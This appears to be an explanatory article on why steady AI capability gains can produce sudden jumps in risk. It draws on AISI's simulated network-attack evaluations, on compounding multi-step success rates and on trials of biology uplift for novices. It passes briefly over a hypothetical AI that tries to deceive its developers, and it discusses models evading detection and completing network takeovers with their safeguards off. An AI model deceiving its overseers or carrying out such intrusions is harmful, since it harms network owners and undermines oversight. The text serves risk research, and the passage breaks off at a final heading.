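# Smooth AI progress and sudden danger: how the growth of capability differs from the growth of risk

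## Capability curves and risk curves

By the most widely used measures, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024, but the danger from them need not grow at the same rate. Within a few months, a system that gets slightly better each month can go from failing at a serious attack to succeeding at it most of the time. A system can also improve suddenly at chess or mathematics without making the world much more dangerous.

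Capability is what a system can do, and a capability curve plots some measure of it against time, computing power or model version. Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which economists call expected loss. For example, if one attack in a hundred succeeds and a success costs $50 million, the risk per attack is $500,000. A risk curve plots risk against capability or time. A danger threshold is a level of capability at which the risk of catastrophe climbs steeply or all at once.

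Something has to turn the one quantity into the other. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A high score on a hacking test is evidence that an ability exists. It is poor evidence of how often anyone will use the ability, against whom, and what will break. The cyberattack models that they review look for the effect of AI in four places: the number of attackers (A), the attacks each one launches in a year (f), the chance that an attack succeeds (p) and the harm a success does (H). In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the product:

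R = A × f × p × H

Because the factors multiply, modest gains add up quickly. If AI raises each of the four by half, the risk grows fivefold.

Capability affects risk mostly through p, though a tool that novices can handle also raises A. Access determines how many people can use the system, and safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, stop some of them. Defences such as patched software lower p, while others, such as good backups, lower H. Where no human attacker is involved, the system's own tendency to attempt harmful acts unasked takes the place of A and f. So risk can rise a hundredfold on a day when capability does not change, if a public release gives a thousand attackers a tool that only ten had before. It can also fall while capability rises. A risk curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the access, safeguards and defences behind it.

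A made-up example shows how much the shape of the function matters. Suppose a capability score c climbs by exactly one point a month, and the chance that an attack succeeds follows an S-shaped curve centred on a score of 100:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(100 − c))

Attackers make ten attempts a year, each success costs $100 million, and the AI's score rises by one point a month. At a score of 90, an attempt has about one chance in 22,000 of succeeding, and the expected loss is about $45,000 a year. Seven months later, at 97, the chance is 4.7% and the expected loss is $47 million a year. Six months after that, at 103, the chance is 95% and the expected loss is $953 million a year. Nearly all of the increase in expected loss comes in the last six months.

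Now put a leap at the bottom of the same curve. The score goes from 50 to 70 in one month, twenty months of progress at a stroke, and the chance of success stays below one in a trillion. In the notation of calculus,

dR/dt = (dR/dc) × (dc/dt)

or in words: the speed at which risk grows is the steepness of the risk function multiplied by the speed at which capability grows. Where the function is nearly flat, even very fast progress does little harm.

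Safeguards and defences change how expected loss depends on capability in different ways. A safeguard that stops half of the attempts halves the expected loss at every score. If scores rise by one point a month, a defence that requires attackers to be six points more skilled delays the rise in expected loss by six months but doesn't make it less steep.

### Smooth, steep and discontinuous

The S-shaped curve above is steep, but it has no gap in it. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains the difference between a steep change and a gap with two drawings of a cliff. The first is the Heaviside step function, which has one value to the left of a point, another to the right, and nothing between. The second drops just as far and looks the same from a distance, but it passes through every height on the way down. If AI progress resembles the second cliff,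 there would be in-between systems, such as one that tries to deceive its developers and is bad at it. Kulveit warns that "continuity does not imply safety", and people disagree about whether anyone would notice such a system and act in time.

Whether a curve looks like a cliff also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit's example is AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs whose leap over their predecessors looks much smaller when the axis shows learning effort instead of dates. Suppose a model's score rises five points each time the computing power used to train it doubles. A developer doubles that power every six months, so the score rises ten points a year. Then the developer opens a much larger data centre and trains the next model with sixteen times the power of the last one. That is four doublings, so the score rises twenty points. The new model is exactly on the old line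 when scores are plotted against doublings of computing power, but a plot by date shows a jump, because a single release has added two years' worth of progress.

The reverse can happen too. A reader who replied to Kulveit pointed out that a system able to improve itself might gain a great deal of power on a fixed amount of compute. Its power would then rise vertically when plotted against compute, but smoothly when plotted against time.

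Developers release models one at a time, so any record of the best score so far rises in steps, and mathematically every step is a discontinuity. A useful definition of discontinuity therefore has to separate large steps from small ones. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a jump as an advance that pushes some measure well above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years of earlier progress the same improvement would have taken. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do.) In the ratings of chess programs, AI Impacts finds a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

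Jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote its page on the subject. It excludes a measure's first rise from zero, because this method would count the first scooter ever built as infinitely many years of progress. It also acknowledges that the size of a jump depends on a judgement about how to extend the old trend.

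Capability can grow smoothly or jump, and risk can respond mildly or steeply. Everyday life has examples of all four combinations.

| | Risk changes little, or gradually | Risk rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows smoothly** | A car speeds up from 30 to 40 km/h, and its stopping distance lengthens a little with each extra km/h | A toddler grows about a centimetre a month and one week can reach the knobs of the stove |
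| **Capability jumps** | A pupil swaps long division for a pocket calculator | A gardener swaps a handsaw for a chainsaw |

A toddler's growth chart doesn't show in which week the child will first be able to reach the stove. To predict that, a parent also has to measure the height of the stove.

### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes one of the two capability curves that matter most here. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model that has at least four test results. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several tests. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are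 meaningful. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The largest increases between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came with two reasoning models, o1-mini in September 2024 (6.6 points) and o1 that December (6.0 more). At the older rate of 6 points a year, each increase equals about one year of progress, which is noticeable but far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for.

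Epoch's line can also help identify the next jump. Extended to 12 November 2026, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. A new leading model released that day would stand out from the trend only if it scored above 174.

A curve can also steepen without a jump. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent part of 2026 studying the company Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that recent progress has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the gain to AI that helps with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up, at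 the model Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He argues that this reading no longer holds when the company's unreleased models are included, because the whole line then steepens.

METR is better known for the other capability curve, the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs.

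The growth has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The doubling time was about four months in later estimates. The estimates have become less certain as models ran out of tasks they could fail. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes as the upper edge of the range. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

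Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities still grow exponentially while work that calls for judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

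A time horizon that doubles every four months can look smooth or steep, depending on the vertical axis. It grows eightfold in a year, so a horizon of one hour becomes 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. This curve bends sharply upwards on an axis marked in hours, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. Epoch AI takes the logarithm for this reason. However, equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

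*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends this criticism, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. Test scores may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. If Lewis is right, both the smoothness of progress and the size of any jump depend partly on the scale used to measure capability.

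The objection works well against claims about capability, but much less well against claims about risk over time. However the score in the made-up example is rescaled, the expected loss still rises from $47 million to $953 million in six months, because neither dollars nor months depend on the score. But with an uneven scale, we can't tell in advance where the rise will begin.

It is also unclear whether either curve tracks what AI achieves outside a test. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's does not. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own everyday work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

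How much this point matters for risk depends on the harm. A computer can check whether attack code works, so test results may be a fair guide to that part of a cyberattack. Growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory is slow, physical work that is hard to score automatically, so benchmark scores could rise much faster than the danger.

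## A simulated 32-step network attack

Working attack code is only one part of a cyberattack. An intruder trying to take control of a company's network has to complete dozens of tasks in a row, on several machines, and can get stuck on any of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to find out how far a model gets through such a sequence without human help.

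The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the target as small and weakly defended. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover the break-in. No security staff watch the network, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Each run ends after at most 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

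In AISI's April 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never reached the end. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps, a little over a third more, but it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results from May, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which the April version had failed every time. AISI points out that this improvement came without a new model release, so a chart with one point per release would have missed it.

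With only ten runs, two equally good versions of Mythos would show a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five by chance. GPT-5.5's three completions are also relevant to a dispute about how exceptional Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos as a unique leap, but it is less reassuring about the danger, since it means that two companies had reached this level by May.

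AISI also uses a collection of shorter hacking tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off or the start of a new trend.

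### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

AISI then built harder targets with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence. It published results for the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", on 1 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, this network has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not plant an attack route in it.

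Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the simulation. OpenAI had been unable to rule out "Critical" cyber risk for GPT-6 Astra, the level above "High" in its safety policy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%.

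AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, which took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

### How small gains per step add up

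Some simple arithmetic shows how a model that improves gradually can go from no complete attacks to many. Suppose a model has the same chance p of success at every step, and that the steps are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing all n is

P(all n steps) = pⁿ

The average number of steps before the first failure is the sum of the chances of completing one step, two steps and so on:

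E = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For an attack of 32 steps, the two formulas give:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Suppose new models raise the success rate on each step by one percentage point a month. In the ten months it takes to go from 80% to 90%, the share of attacks that complete all 32 steps rises from almost zero to 3%. Eight months later, at 98%, about half of all attacks succeed. Over those eight months, the average number of steps completed rises less than threefold, while the chance of a complete attack rises fifteenfold.

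By the same formula, a model needs a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of its runs and 98.4% to finish 60%. So the newer Mythos could finish twice as many runs as the April version with a gain of only about two percentage points per step.

### Where the formula fails

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step. At that rate, about 22% of its runs should have reached the end, but none of the ten did. In the April result, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to 97.6% per step and a completion rate of 46%, but it finished 3 runs of 10. Either shortfall alone could be bad luck. If the formula were right, Opus 4.6 would still have about a 9% chance of finishing none of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview about a 25% chance of finishing three or fewer. Bad luck is a less likely explanation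 for both shortfalls together.

Steps of unequal difficulty would explain this. A model that always succeeds at 31 of the steps but always fails at the seventeenth would complete 16 steps on every attempt and never finish. Its average success rate over the 32 steps would be 97%, which the formula would convert to a completion rate of 36%. For a given average success rate per step, the chance of finishing is highest when all the steps are equally hard. A single very hard step can reduce it to zero.

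Some evidence suggests that models do face steps like this. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied ten models on 71 short hacking exercises. Newer models solved exercises that older ones could not, and the gains were largest on the hardest exercises. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models compared, stopped making progress well before its budget ran out, as would be expected if it had reached a step that it could not complete even with more time.

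Clustered errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that in half of its runs a model finds a good approach early and never fails, while in the other half it misunderstands the network and succeeds at only 90% of steps. Its average success rate is 95% per step, so the formula predicts a 19% chance of finishing. The actual chance is 52%, because every good run reaches the end and so do about 3% of the others.

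Mistakes can also spoil later steps. Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber skills of AI models, built *CyScenarioBench* to test models on whole attack scenarios, because many models do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or repair their own errors. A success rate measured on isolated tasks can therefore be too high to use in the formula.

The formula also allows only one attempt per step, whereas a model in the simulation can retry until it runs out of tokens. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, a model with one attempt per step completes all 32 steps about once in 90,000 runs. With two attempts per step it finishes 5% of runs, with three 42%, and with four 77%. The model's skill is the same in all four cases, and only its budget increases. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on "The Last Ones" were still gaining steps when they reached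 the limit of 100 million tokens.

Even so, the newest models seem to fit the formula's prediction that a modest gain on single tasks can accompany a much larger gain on a long chain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks that each test a single skill. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws. On the long chain of tasks in "Zero Energy", GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The comparison is rough, because the tests come from different organisations and a score of 100% can understate the improvement.

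### Are sudden abilities a product of the scoring?

AI researchers had argued about this kind of jump before AISI built its simulations. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent leaps in ability come from the scoring. Many tests give a point only for a fully correct answer. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting the whole answer right, and at 90% per digit the chance is 59%. Scoring only whole answers can therefore make a steady improvement look like a leap. Quanta Magazine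 reports that the three researchers found a steady climb when they scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence a model got right.

*From Approximation to Emergence* puts the argument in general form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives each model a hidden score Z that rises smoothly with the model's size s, and a test that reports only how often the score exceeds a pass mark τ:

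A(s) = P(Z > τ)

A stays close to zero while nearly all of a model's attempts fall short of the pass mark. A can then rise quickly as most attempts come to pass it, even if Z improves at a constant pace throughout.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which gives a model partial credit for being nearly right. Improvement still began at a particular level of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of its training text. The paper proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size.

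Loss is not a fully reliable guide either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. It also explains that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the resulting models can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it, while average performance over many such models rises gradually.

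*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear sharply even when researchers measure the probability of each correct token. The researchers could also bring out an ability early by altering a few attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to another. To explain how sudden gains can produce smooth progress, the paper draws on an earlier hypothesis that a model learns many small skills, each abruptly, and that the sum of these jumps looks like a smooth curve.

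So pass-or-fail scoring explains some of the jumps, and others seem to be real. That matters for long attacks, because a model may learn the skill it lacks abruptly. A model that always fails at step 17 but succeeds 99% of the time at each of the other 31 steps would complete about 15 steps on average and never finish the attack. If the next version learned the missing skill and succeeded 99% of the time at step 17 too, it would average 27 steps and finish 72% of its runs. A general score built from dozens of benchmarks would barely change.

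### Does the harm come only at the end?

Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether abilities appear suddenly, and partial credit is a sensible way to score models for that question. But if an attack does damage only once the intruder controls the whole network, a pass-or-fail score measures the damage. Giving a model partial credit for 22 of the 32 steps makes its progress look smoother but doesn't change the expected loss.

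However, a real intrusion usually does some harm even if it only partly succeeds. An intruder can copy files long before controlling every machine, and a company that discovers a failed attack still has to investigate it, reset passwords and rebuild computers. An outage also does harm, however far into the network the attackers get. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days.

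Unfinished attacks can also make later ones easier. In the tests behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress of a different model. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that AI agents may exploit systems faster and more cheaply when the victim has not fully repaired the damage from an earlier incident. A company that stops an attack at step 20 and cleans up badly may leave the next attacker with only the last 12 steps.

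Harm from incomplete attacks changes the shape of the risk curve. Suppose each completed step costs the victim $50,000 and a full takeover costs another $20 million. At a success rate of 80% per step, the average attack costs $216,000, more than nine-tenths of it from individual steps. At 98%, the average attack costs $11.6 million, about nine-tenths of it from takeovers. The expected loss therefore grows 54-fold between the two success rates. If only takeovers did harm, it would grow about 660-fold, from a much lower starting point.

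The curve is still steep, but it starts to rise earlier. Victims suffer moderate losses while full takeovers are still rare, so governments and companies have a chance to notice that attacks are getting further. They would have to record how far each failed attack got, because counts of major breaches alone would leave out most of the warning signs.

### What changes when someone defends the network

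AISI draws a narrow conclusion from "The Last Ones": Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. It says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. "Zero Energy" comes closer to a real company's network, with automated protection on its computers and a separate workstation for administrators, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many remaining differences:

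- Neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack while it was under way.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and an important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

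The lack of defenders matters so much because it makes failed attempts free. Suppose again that each attempt at a step succeeds 70% of the time and that the model can try as often as it likes, but that each failed attempt now carries a chance d that someone notices and ends the attack. The chance of getting through one step is then

s = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3d)

If defenders notice 1% of failed attempts, the model completes all 32 steps in 87% of runs. If they notice 10%, it does so in 26% of runs, and if they notice half, in about one run in 500. The model's skill is the same in each case, so we can infer little about the risk to a defended network from a result on an undefended one until someone measures what share of failed attempts the defenders notice.

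There is little evidence so far about d, the chance of detection after a failed attempt. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so this skill hardly improved while others approached their maximum. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Evasion still seems to deserve close attention because, under the same formula, a model that reduced d from 10% to 5% would complete 51% of its attacks instead of 26%.

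Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that "Zero Energy" does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Many such networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI expects the models to be more capable than its tests showed.

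A low success rate would not protect every company either, because attackers can try many targets. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on "Zero Energy" cost a median of $168. If each attack cost that much and 5% succeeded, an attacker would pay an average of $3,360 per takeover, which is small next to the damage a takeover can do. This calculation leaves out the cost of first getting into each network and assumes that the attacker can use the model without its safeguards.

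That last assumption holds only for some models. A developer can refuse harmful requests to a closed model and cut off customers who misuse it, but loses that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, performed about as well on AISI's long simulations as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Overall, AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements. Haigh expects open models to match the hacking skills of the Astra models during 2027. The NCSC advises organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, not days.

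## Help with biological weapons

An AI model that gets stuck in a simulated network can start another run straight away. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to do slow physical work: obtain materials, carry out several different laboratory procedures and then use the weapon. A failure at any stage can end the attempt or delay it by weeks.

A good answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of danger. Suppose AI help raises a person's chance of success at one stage from 20% to 100%. If the person has no chance at the next stage, the help adds nothing to the risk. If they have some chance at every other stage, the same help makes them five times as likely to succeed overall. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the amount by which AI help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

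Tests of knowledge, which involve no lab work, gave worrying results early on. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

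### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published test of how well novices do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet. The 77 in the other could also use the best AI models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

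The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless versions of the real materials. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
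|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five people succeeded without AI and four succeeded with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this result is no reason to think AI makes novices perform worse.

The trial doesn't show that AI is useless to them either. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

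The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But as with the simulated network attack, a measure of partial progress can improve while the number of completed chains stays the same.

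### How measurement error grows along a chain

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI reduces the chance of success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it).

Uncertainty of that size matters much more over a chain than at a single task. Take an invented chain of five stages, with a 30% chance of success at each. If the stages are independent, the product rule from the network attack gives about one complete success in 400 attempts. If AI multiplies the chance at each stage by u, it multiplies the chance of completing the chain by u⁵:

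| Effect of AI at each stage | Chance at each stage | Effect over five stages | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | none | 0.24% |
| × 0.74 | 22% | × 0.22 | 0.05% |
| × 1.4 | 42% | × 5.4 | 1.3% |
| × 2.62 | 79% | × 123 | 30% |

At one stage, the top of the interval is three and a half times the bottom. Over five stages, it is more than 550 times, so the same measurement would fit anything from a fall in the risk to about a fifth of its original level to a rise of more than 120 times.

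This calculation assumes that AI has the same effect at every stage, so any error in the estimate repeats at all five. If the effect differed by stage and the errors were unrelated, high and low values would partly cancel, and the range over five stages would shrink to between roughly 1.3 and 22 times. The correct range is probably somewhere between this one and the original, because the trial's interval reflects both uncertainty about the average effect and variation from task to task.

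The possible increase is also limited because no chance can exceed 100%. A stage that starts at 30% has room to grow by a factor of 2.62. The cell-growing task started at 55%, so help could have raised it by a factor of at most about 1.8.

A real chain also includes stages that the trial didn't measure, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also did not have to carry the product of one task into the next. If AI doesn't help with one of the five stages, the middle estimate falls from 5.4 to 3.8.

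The most doubtful assumption is that the stages are independent. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the non-profit Active Site's account of its trial, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. But multiplying the rates in the first table gives 1.2% without AI and about 2% with it, well below the actual completion rates of 6.6% and 5.2%.

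Part of the gap comes from the rules, which let people attempt the virus task only after they had kept cells alive. But even if everyone who produced the virus had also passed the cell-growing task, the rates would be only 2.2% and 2.8% if success on the other two tasks were independent. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between people. Careful, persistent novices tend to do well at every task, and those who drop out fail several at once.

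When success at different stages is correlated like this, uplift compounds less. In the extreme case, the same 30% of people succeed at all five stages. AI that raises this group to 42% then raises complete successes by a factor of 1.4, not 5.4. The statistical model of Hong and colleagues also shows little compounding. It estimates a factor of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although 1.42 cubed would be 2.9. One likely reason is that the model allows for differences in skill, and the people who finish everything are mostly those who needed the least help. Another is that AI did not seem to help with assembling DNA.

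Better risk models replace the simple product with conditional chances:

P(all stages) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given success at 1) × P(stage 3, given success at 1 and 2) × …

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to build such a model. An event tree branches at each success or failure, and a Bayesian network records which events depend on which. They warn that simpler models treat the factors as independent and so miss these dependencies. But the conditional probabilities are hard to measure, because researchers have to follow the same people through every stage, and few people reach the last one.

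### Would newer models help more?

The trial ended in August 2025, and as of November 2026 nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Righetti, who worked on the trial, explains in his post for METR that such evidence arrives late because the project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies launched four leading models while the participants were still at work. He proposes running a new trial about every six months.

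How much better novices would do today depends on what held them back in 2025. Better AI models should help if the problem was bad advice from the models, but may change little if the advice was good and the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it.

Bad advice was certainly part of the problem. The models explained step-by-step procedures fairly well, such as growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which suggests that the trial underestimates the help a novice could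 get now.

There is also evidence for the other explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. By the end of the trial, the AI users found the models less helpful than they had in the second week, while the people without AI had become more confident that it would have helped them.

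Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that society should not rely on people lacking it to prevent misuse, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results support this argument, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. The other two core tasks support it less, since more than four-fifths of the participants failed each one, with or without AI.

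A larger and more recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), measured planning instead of laboratory work. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without help from a leading, then unreleased AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

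The model produced no material uplift in biology, although the experts rated its instruction as equal to an expert teacher's in 19% of cases. It produced material uplift only for the radiological plans, and the developers found none when they tested again after adding safeguards. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores reflect what experts think would work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. This makes the 2025 trial a less reliable guide to present risk, though the evidence doesn't show how many novices would complete the work with such guidance.

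### A risk curve drawn from judgement

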